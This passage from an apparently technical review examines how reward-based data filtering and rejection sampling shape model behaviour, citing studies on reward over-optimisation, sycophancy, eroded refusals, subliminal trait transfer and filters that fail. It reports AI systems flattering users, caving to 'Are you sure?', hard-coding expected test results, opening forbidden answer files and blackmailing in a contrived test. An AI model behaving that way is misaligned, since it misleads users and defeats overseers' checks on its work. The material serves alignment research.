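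In the benchmark's PPO experiments, the reward model's compatibility with the training setup mattered more than its accuracy. Results fell sharply when the reward model was built on a Llama chat model instead of one from the Tülu line, even if it was highly accurate. They also fell when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap for the Llama-based reward models.

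Rejection-sampling fine-tuning lies between these two experiments. The correlation of 0.87 should give some indication of the quality of its training set, but the experiment doesn't show whether the training step weakens the relationship as much as PPO does. Benchmark accuracy can therefore help a developer narrow the list of reward models, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

### What repeated rounds do

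Repeating selection with the same reward model makes the overall selection much stricter. In the ideal case described earlier, $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$ selection match one round with $n^k$ answers, so a limit of 16 answers per round doesn't limit the total selection. In the example using Gao's formula, the gain would be 0.90 after one round, 1.00 after two, 0.88 after three and 0.37 after five. Sampling new answers each round doesn't average out the errors, because the reward model overrates the same features every time.

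Variety shrinks at the same rate. After one round of best-of-4 selection, half of the kept answers come from the top 16 percent of the original model's answers by reward score. After three rounds, half come from the top 1.1 percent, and after five, half come from the top 0.07 percent. The reward score may still be rising slightly, but each round leaves less variety to select from.

Mixing some of the original model's unselected answers into each training set slows this down. Let $\lambda$ be their share. The distribution after round $k+1$ is

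$$p_{k+1} = \lambda p_0 + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{select}(p_k).$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.2, every answer keeps at least a fifth of its original probability, so none disappears. The top-scoring answers can still dominate the rest. After three rounds of best-of-4 selection, they would be about 36 times as probable as at the start, compared with 64 times without mixing. But mixing leaves a fifth of the training data no better than before.

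Developers can instead collect new preference labels in every round, so that the reward model trains on answers the current model writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a design like Gao's. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts per round, and proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels. They then used PPO to train a language model with 410 million parameters against the proxy. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds.

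In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. When each round started again from the original fine-tuned model, the score no longer collapsed by the fourth round, and the proxy agreed much more closely with the gold model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest labels or on a mixed sample of constant size, partly because the combined set was four times as large by the fourth round.

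Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. Even in later rounds, the distributions moved apart again when training went far enough, although their averages remained closer. A reward filter keeps only the highest-scoring examples, and the averages are a poor guide to errors among them.

Averaging the reward models from all rounds did not help much. At 70 million parameters, the average was no better than the latest reward model alone. The likely reason is that the models made similar mistakes. If $M$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $c$, the error of their average has variance

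$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right).$$

In the example with an error variance of 3, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the correlation with quality from 0.50 to 0.76. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the correlation with quality would rise only to 0.51. With proxies of 160 million parameters, ensembles did better and came close to training one proxy on all the labels. Taking the lowest of the models' scores, which is more cautious than averaging, improved in the same way.

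Recovery from over-optimisation depended most on which model each round started from. When each round continued from the previous round's model, as in RAFT, a model that had over-optimised the proxy did not recover. Its output lost entropy, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite the fresh labels. Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable, although it discards what the model learned in earlier rounds.

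These results come from small models under heavy optimisation. Reaching 50 nats by best-of-n selection would take more than $10^{22}$ answers per prompt, so one round of filtering never reaches the KL divergence at which the first-round models collapsed. PPO and selection also use their KL divergence differently, so the figures don't convert directly. The findings more useful for rejection-sampling fine-tuning support labelling some of the current model's answers before each new round, keeping the old labels, and being ready to restart from the original model if the current model's answers have become uniform.

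## How selection changes sycophancy, refusal and reward hacking

A filter can raise the average quality of a training set and still make one kind of bad answer more common. Whether this happens depends on how common such answers are at each score. Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, prove a condition for best-of-n selection in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

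For a given prompt, let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ misbehaves, for example by confirming a user's mistake. If $\eta(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, the highest-scoring of $n$ answers misbehaves at least as often as an ordinary answer, and its misbehavior rate never falls as $n$ grows. If $\eta(s)$ never rises with $s$, the reverse holds.

Best-of-n selection uses only the scores, so the kept answer misbehaves with the probability that goes with its score:

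$$P(\text{kept answer misbehaves}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big].$$

Drawing more answers moves the highest score, $S_{\max}$, upwards, and the average of a rising function moves up with it.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt score high and half score low, and that 30 percent of the high-scoring answers misbehave but only 10 percent of the low-scoring ones do. An answer picked at random then misbehaves 20 percent of the time. If we sample four answers and keep the one with the highest score, it comes from the high-scoring half 15 times in 16, and the misbehaviour rate rises to 28.75 percent. With 16 samples, the rate is almost exactly 30 percent. If the low-scoring answers are instead the ones that misbehave 30 percent of the time, and the high-scoring ones 10 percent, selection lowers the rate to 11.25 percent with four samples and almost exactly 10 percent with 16.

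Africa and Mani's main text words the result as an "if and only if", but their proof shows only that a steady rise is enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that covers the other cases. When no two answers tie, selection changes the misbehaviour rate by exactly

$$n \,\text{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{n-1}\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 for an answer that misbehaves and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the answer's percentile by score. The direction can change with $n$. Suppose 30 percent of answers misbehave in the bottom half of scores, 10 percent between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 40 percent in the top tenth. The overall rate is 23 percent. Best-of-4 selection lowers it to 21.6 percent, but best-of-16 selection raises it to 34.4. A developer who checked the effect with four samples and then moved to 16 would get the opposite of what the check predicted.

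The covariance also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the ordinary misbehaviour rate. This factor is 0.25 when half of the answers show the misbehaviour and 0.0475 when 95 percent do, so selection has little effect on a prompt that the model nearly always answers well or nearly always answers badly.

### Retraining models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani tested selection on models they had trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they used about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the assistant confirms a user's correct answer, then checked whether the model also confirmed wrong ones. To produce reward hacking, they used examples of gaming a task, such as hard-coding the results a software test expects. They also used risky financial advice to induce emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training), and they induced a spurious correlation between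 mentions of ambience in restaurant reviews and positive ratings.

Each model then generated several answers to each new prompt. The researchers used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score on RewardBench 2, to select one answer per prompt. They then fine-tuned each model on its selected answers, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on one unselected answer per prompt. Both versions covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with five seeds each, or 20 runs per behaviour.

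| Behaviour | No selection: runs in which it fell | No selection: mean change, in points | Reward model: runs in which it fell | Reward model: mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 14 of 20 | −7.1 | 13 of 20 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 16 of 20 | −0.8 | 15 of 20 | −0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.2 | 8 of 20 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | 6 of 20 | −0.7 | 2 of 20 | +1.5 |

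Training on answers selected by the reward model reduced reward hacking by 6.2 points, but the drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Training on unselected answers reduced it slightly more (see the columns for no selection), so the drop can't be credited to the reward model. The average effects of training with and without selection clearly differ only for sycophancy, by 2.2 points.

Africa and Mani therefore credit most of the effects to a shift in the training distribution. They argue that the model's own answers to new prompts differ from the data that taught it to misbehave, and that training on them weakens fragile habits whichever answers a scorer picks. Other experiments support this. They compared one to 16 candidates per prompt under three other selection methods, using reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using a single candidate, which leaves nothing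 to select, gave the best or nearly the best reduction every time. The source of the training answers mattered more. Reward hacking fell further when half of them came from another 8-billion-parameter model, but most of the reduction disappeared when half came from a 70-billion-parameter model.

They also plotted $\eta(s)$ for those methods, dividing the answers into ten groups by score. Most of the curves were nearly flat, with less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest misbehaviour rates. In one of the sloped curves, hacking was least common among the highest-scoring answers. The proposition predicts that selection reduces hacking in this case, but in an appendix they interpret the curve as evidence for an increase.

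The reported rise in sycophancy under selection was only 2.2 points, which could be consistent with the flat sycophancy curves. If misbehaviour rose steadily by 9 points from the bottom tenth of scores to the top tenth, best-of-3 selection would raise it by about 2.5 points in the training answers. A slope too slight to count as a trend in these plots could explain the difference in sycophancy, but not a large fall in reward hacking. Africa and Mani did not report such a curve for the Skywork scores, so its slope in the reward-model experiment is unknown.

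They suggest that sycophancy resists retraining because it is a more stable behavior than reward hacking. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

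However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The models without selection always chose the most likely next token, whereas most of the selection methods drew random samples, so the two sets of answers differed before any scoring. The baseline described earlier, which keeps one of the sampled answers at random, would avoid this problem. Chance could also explain the difference in counts, since a Fisher exact test of 2 runs in 20 against 6 in 20 gives a p-value of 0.24. The paper's p-value for sycophancy, 0.0004, is for a test of whether 2 in 20 differs from an even split, not whether selection did worse than no selection.

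Most of the other selection methods also raised sycophancy. Keeping the answer that the model itself gave the highest average probability raised it by 4.2 points, and asking the model to revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. Revision started from the same kind of draft that the unselected models trained on, so random sampling of the draft can't explain the 7.8-point rise. But a separate reranking model, choosing among answers from three decoding methods, lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points, so not every scorer favours agreeable answers.

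The results depended heavily on the starting model. Averaged over all methods except the reward model, retraining raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, the kind of model that developers more often use for rejection sampling. In a smaller test at 70 billion parameters, with one seed, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani relied on LLM judges for many of their measurements. A model that learned to confirm wrong divisors from 20 examples may also differ from one that learned flattery over months of training on human preferences.

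### How preference data reward agreement

If an ordinary reward model gives sycophantic answers higher scores, it must have learned to do so from its training data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues labelled features of the answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that preference models often scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correct one.

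Newer reward models still have this fault, but less severely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions in which the user suggests an answer. It used only questions for which the model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, so a preference for the user's wrong answer could not be explained by failure to recognize the right one. All five showed statistically significant sycophancy, but the four newer models did much better than an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates modern chatbots.

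LLM judges may favor sycophantic answers more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of answers that differed in one stylistic feature. LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge could thus introduce a preference for flattery that the raters did not have.

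Human preference data favour agreement less consistently than the early finding suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including HH-RLHF and the public votes of Chatbot Arena, and graded agreement according to whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The differences were often largest where agreeing was appropriate. Some of a reward model's apparent bias towards agreement may therefore be correct, since users are often right.

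The reward's bias towards agreement is hard to remove. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy, and it is a penalty on agreement. They define sycophancy only for prompts in which the user's belief is false, so a developer who wants to apply the penalty in a filter must first know which users are wrong. A penalty on all agreement would also exclude answers that confirm a correct claim. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this gap changed the trained models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

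Written principles alone don't prevent the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model with a separate weight for each behaviour on a list. The researchers fitted the weights to the preferences of a Gemma model that judged answers by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. In an ordinary reward model this would have been hidden in the parameters, but here the weight is visible. The researchers then fitted a version that allowed only zero or negative weights on undesirable behaviours. This constraint does little when the grader fails to notice flattery, because the answer then gets a low sycophancy score and even a large penalty barely changes its reward.

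### Refusals under a helpfulness score

The effect in Africa and Mani's proposition can be strong, as an example with refusal shows. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90 percent of the time, and a helpfulness score ranks any answer that complies above any refusal. With 16 samples, at least one answer complies 81 percent of the time, and best-of-n selection then keeps it. A model that complied 10 percent of the time would therefore be trained on a set in which about 81 percent of answers comply.

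A pool filter can lose refusals in a different way. If refusals score about 0.3 for helpfulness and ordinary answers about 0.7, a cutoff of 0.5 removes the refusals along with the harmful prompts they answer. The remaining data may contain nothing unsafe, but it has no refusals for the model to learn from. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless examples weakened a model's existing refusals.

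User satisfaction, like a helpfulness score, can penalize justified refusals, so WildReward had to correct the labels from users who complained about such refusals.

Developers can score safety separately and then decide how to combine the two scores. The table gives invented scores for three answers to one harmful request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
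| Refusal that offers a safe alternative | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Ranking by helpfulness alone selects the full instructions, ranking by safety alone selects the bare refusal, and ranking by the plain average selects the refusal with an alternative. But in an average, high helpfulness can offset low safety. If helpfulness gets three quarters of the weight, the full instructions rank first again, scoring 0.70 against 0.60. Requiring a safety score of at least 0.5 and then ranking by helpfulness selects the refusal with an alternative, however helpful the harmful answer seems. This method still depends on the safety scorer, and if every sampled answer falls below the minimum, the developer has to drop the prompt or write an answer.

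In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes building refusals into the supervised fine-tuning data from the start. The developers collected unsafe prompts, including common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and balanced them with safe ones. They wrapped the unsafe prompts in templates that encourage suitable refusals. For prompts about self-harm, for instance, the template encourages the model to mention suicide prevention helplines. A content-safety classifier then filtered the answers.

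The safe prompts matter because a classifier that checks only for harm would pass a model that refused everything. NVIDIA also used narrow rules for faults that a general quality score could easily miss. For example, after audits found that some teacher models' reasoning promoted nationalistic narratives, NVIDIA removed those examples by searching for phrases such as "our values".

### Unsafe answers marked as chosen

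Filtering by safety labels can keep harmful answers even when the labels are accurate. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) audited two public preference datasets that developers often use for safety training. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. In 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82.2 percent of the chosen answers unsafe. The annotators had marked the safer of two answers, which could still be harmful.

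Kumar and colleagues' totals don't support their description of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted". The breakdown below combines the shares of safe and unsafe answers with the number of pairs that passed the filter.

| Judgment of the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
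| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Truly inverted pairs are rare in both datasets. The usual problem in PKU-SafeRLHF is that neither answer is safe. If each answer had an independent 10 percent chance of being safe, both would be unsafe in 81 percent of pairs, and in those pairs even a perfect annotator could only choose the less harmful answer.

When both answers in a preference pair are unsafe, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer would teach the model to give unsafe answers, and DPO might too. A reward model could learn a correct ranking from such pairs, but not how to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Requiring a minimum reward margin between the two answers doesn't solve the problem, since one unsafe answer can be much worse than another.

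HH-RLHF's labels often reflect helpfulness, and 87.2 percent of its rejected answers were safe. When a user asked for a senator's home address, the preferred answer was "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one was a polite refusal. The preferred answer reveals nothing, so a safety classifier might well rate both answers as safe, but the pair still rewards willingness over refusal. Counting inverted pairs would therefore miss some pairs that discourage refusal.

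The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840, or 11.8 percent. They compared GPT-4o-mini's safety labels with human labels on 200 answers from their later evaluations, and the two agreed on 93 percent. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled safe an answer that people considered unsafe. If it made the same kind of mistake on the datasets, the true share of unsafe chosen answers would be higher than the measured 82.2 percent.

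### Few direct tests of refusal

Few studies seem to test directly how reward filtering changes refusal. A direct test would compare models trained on filtered and randomly selected data from the same pool, measuring how often they comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Both measures are needed because a model could do perfectly on the first by refusing every request, or on the second by refusing none.

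Kumar and colleagues measured both harmful answers and wrong refusals after training three models with DPO on their cleaned pairs. Other developers had already removed the models' safety training. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from about 85 percent to 23.5 percent. On XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the trained models wrongly refused between 0 and 1.6 percent of prompts. This shows that a model can learn to refuse from filtered pairs without refusing too much. It doesn't show that the filter helped, because the researchers didn't train a model on the uncleaned pairs for comparison. The filter also used an LLM judge's safety verdicts, not reward scores. The rate of wrong refusals may be low partly because the starting models hardly refused at all.

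Africa and Mani measured compliance with harmful requests using StrongREJECT, on which a higher score means more harmful help. The average score rose from 0.003 before retraining to 0.113 afterwards, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. They don't report the reward-model runs separately, so reward selection may not have contributed to the increase. The models had been deliberately damaged before retraining, so they may have given poor answers to everything until retraining restored their ability to give useful ones, harmful or not. Comparing the reward-model runs with the unselected runs could help show whether selection contributed.

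Reducing sycophancy also does not necessarily make a model refuse more harmful requests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models on a mix of sycophantic answers and ordinary instruction data, while intervening on the models' internal activations to limit how much sycophancy they learned. In the largest model, the intervention cut sycophancy by 62 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1 percent, and in the smallest model they fell.

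Ordinary fine-tuning on the sycophantic answers substantially weakened refusal once the researchers added a sentence urging the model to comply. The best version of the intervention recovered about 95 percent of the loss in the largest model. Half of the training examples in the main runs were sycophantic, a far larger share than a slightly biased filter would add. Still, a model trained on data from a reward filter that admits flattering answers could refuse plain harmful requests but comply when users insist, so developers should test both cases.

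## Behaviours that survive the removal of bad examples

A model can still show a behaviour after a filter has removed every visible instance of it from the training data, because the model may also learn the behaviour from examples that don't show it.

Suppose each training example pushes the model towards the behaviour by some amount, with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1 across the dataset. A developer scores every example for the behaviour and removes the top quarter. If score and push are jointly normal with correlation $c$, the mean push of the remaining examples is

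$$m - 0.42\,c.$$

With $m$ at 0.5 and $c$ at 0.3, the mean push falls only from 0.50 to 0.37. A perfect score would lower it to 0.08. Filtering therefore does little when most examples push slightly in the same direction and the score detects only open displays of the behaviour. It works much better when a few recognisable examples account for the whole push.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

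The extreme case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, a prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes picks up the trait, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Filtering out mentions of cats could not prevent this, because the training data contain none. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

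A short calculation shows why it helps if teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's parameters have since moved by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A training step of size $\eta$ that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves its parameters by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

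$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's parameters therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different parameters, it would have a different $J$ and this guarantee would not hold. The calculation assumes the student copies the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses only sampled text.

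*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. If that is right, subliminal learning in this strict sense matters less to developers who train all the parameters. But traits can also pass between models with different starting points.

### Changing the teacher or dropping the prompts

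Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*, an informal update by Engels and Nanda from June 2026, studied three traits that Gemini shows after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first was negative emotion, which an LLM judge rated from 0 to 10 after the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong. The second was date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The third was blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data because its previous update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

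The researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, an open model that showed neither date confusion nor blackmail after its own fine-tuning. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's training data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini model on several sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers, which two other models had written. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

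Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts, so the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

The team had started with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails, and these results weaken several of them.

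| Hypothesis | Why the trait would survive filtering | Evidence from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple generalisation | Examples too mild to detect lead to stronger forms of the trait | Still open |
| 2. Subliminal learning | The teacher's answers carry the trait even when they are unrelated to it | Against, since teacher and student had different starting points |
| 3a. Persona from pretraining | The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Against a simple version, since the three traits behaved differently |
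| 3b. Persona from post-training | The model infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers, and that assistant has the trait | Still open, with mild support |
| 4a. Underspecification | The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Against for date confusion and blackmail; possible for negative emotion |
| 4b. Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait even with good answers | Against for date confusion and blackmail |
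| 5. Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait | Against for date confusion and blackmail |

The mild support for 3b comes from randomly mixing the two sets of answers. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as it might if each Gemini answer gave the model a little more evidence about what kind of assistant to be. Blackmail emerged with fewer Gemini answers, and its results were noisier.

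The researchers then changed the answers to selected prompts. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where the answer from either set mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. Both traits showed the same pattern.

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
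| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Almost as strong as before |

Changing the teacher on 5 to 7 percent of the prompts removed the trait, while dropping them had almost no effect. This is probably because a replacement answer shows the model a different way to respond, whereas without those prompts the model has to generalise from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain. Google DeepMind describes this as adjacent behaviour leaking in to fill the gap, but could not tell whether the behaviour comes from an inferred persona (3b) or from milder examples (1).

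Blackmail also had causes that a filter would be unlikely to target. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset increased blackmail. These prompts were chosen because at least one of the two sets of answers contained a refusal. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that this tendency transfers. The comparison with Olmo is weaker here, because Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail and may have lacked the ability. Date confusion may be hard for others to replicate. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, a follow-up with open models, left it out after a brief scan found it in none of the candidate teachers.

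Using answers from a different teacher was the change that worked, but the main ways of selecting answers by reward don't do this. Pool filtering drops examples, and best-of-n selection usually replaces one answer with another from the same model. A developer who wants to remove a trait may therefore need to change the teacher, although the fit between teacher and student also affects quality.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

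Preference pairs can pass on a trait through the difference between two teachers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged its answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after DPO.

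About half of the DPO pairs had a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a challenge. A model trained with DPO on these pairs alone gave in 35 percent of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same texts, so the difference must have come from which answers were labelled as chosen.

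Little in the pairs looks like sycophancy. Only 4 percent of the examples have more than one turn, and a text search found 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim by the user, it was chosen 10.6 percent of the time. By these measures, the data should discourage sycophancy.

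Blank and colleagues then trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76 percent of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the teachers that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. This fits Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO, which depends on the same kind of ratio between chosen and rejected answers. Six other methods that train on good and bad answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

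To find the pairs responsible for the sycophancy, the researchers measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then ranked each pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 random pairs from the two-teacher part produced the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70 percent of the whole dataset without weakening the effect.

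Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the search with their own tools. Their LLM judge labelled less than 1 percent of the DPO data sycophantic, with more cases among the rejected answers than the chosen ones. Using an improved detector to remove 30,000 pairs produced a small but statistically significant reduction in sycophancy. They also tried penalising individual answers that the detector flagged. Both methods gave about the same trade-off as a lower learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by giving up some of what DPO teaches.

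Their alternative left the data unchanged and penalised the model for relying on sycophancy to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. They first found a direction $v$ in the model's activations by subtracting the average for ordinary answers from the average for sycophantic ones. During DPO they added the penalty

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle\, \langle z, v\rangle\big)^2\Big],$$

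where $z$ is the activation, $s$ is the model's preference margin between the two answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The first factor measures how much the margin changes when the activation moves along $v$. The second measures how far the activation already lies in that direction. If the factors are 0.5 and 2, the penalty is $\lambda$. If training lowers the first to 0.1, it falls to $0.04\lambda$. The model can still represent sycophancy, but its preferences depend on it less.

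With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. But some related penalties failed, and a developer must know which behaviour to look for. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops such interpretability methods, so an independent replication would be valuable.

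DPO's overall contribution to sycophancy is less certain because its measured effect depends on the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used a different test of whether models change correct answers under pressure, and DPO raised OLMo 3's score by only 3.3 points, or 5.5 percent. Those figures imply a score of about 60 before DPO, which left less room for an increase. On another measure of sycophancy, DPO added 2.2 points, compared with 8.0 from supervised fine-tuning and 11.7 from the final stage of reinforcement learning. These differences do not undermine the experiment with swapped labels.

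### Correct outcomes with bad reasoning

Even when the behaviour appears in the data, a filter that checks only the final answer can miss it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. They used a system prompt to tell the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the incorrect one. The model wrote such a special case in 28 percent of its answers.

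The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected honest solutions and removed remaining hacks, first with an LLM judge and then by reading the answers, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the same model on the 146 clean examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the prompt in the training data, hacking fell.

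The reasoning before each answer may explain why the behaviour survives. Half of the clean examples mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around a test that gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, then wrote a correct function. Training on that example reinforced the thought of cheating as well as the correct code. Rejection sampling with a verifier has the same problem when it keeps correct solutions with flawed reasoning.

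Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the same data affected other models. Training on the clean examples without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model still hacked more when trained without the prompt than with it. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They think this effect is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today, since developers don't normally generate data with a prompt that encourages cheating.

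Filtering with perfect labels can fail in reinforcement learning too. Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on number puzzles in which a forbidden file held the answer. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 percent to 100 percent within ten updates. Removing those attempts before each update prevented this in only one of three runs. A penalty based on the model's activations worked, and the model then solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. One plausible reason is that removing an attempt, unlike penalising it, doesn't train the model away from cheating.

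### Where filtering removed a behaviour

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee tested the same filtering methods on an easy problem and a hard one. For the easy problem, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which induce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after training |
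|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (a simple classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Filtering with the judge eliminated the misalignment. The bad examples came from one distinct source, and the harmless ones did not teach the behaviour. Filtering by activations removed slightly less of the financial advice than filtering by gradients but left half as much misalignment, so it probably found the more harmful examples.

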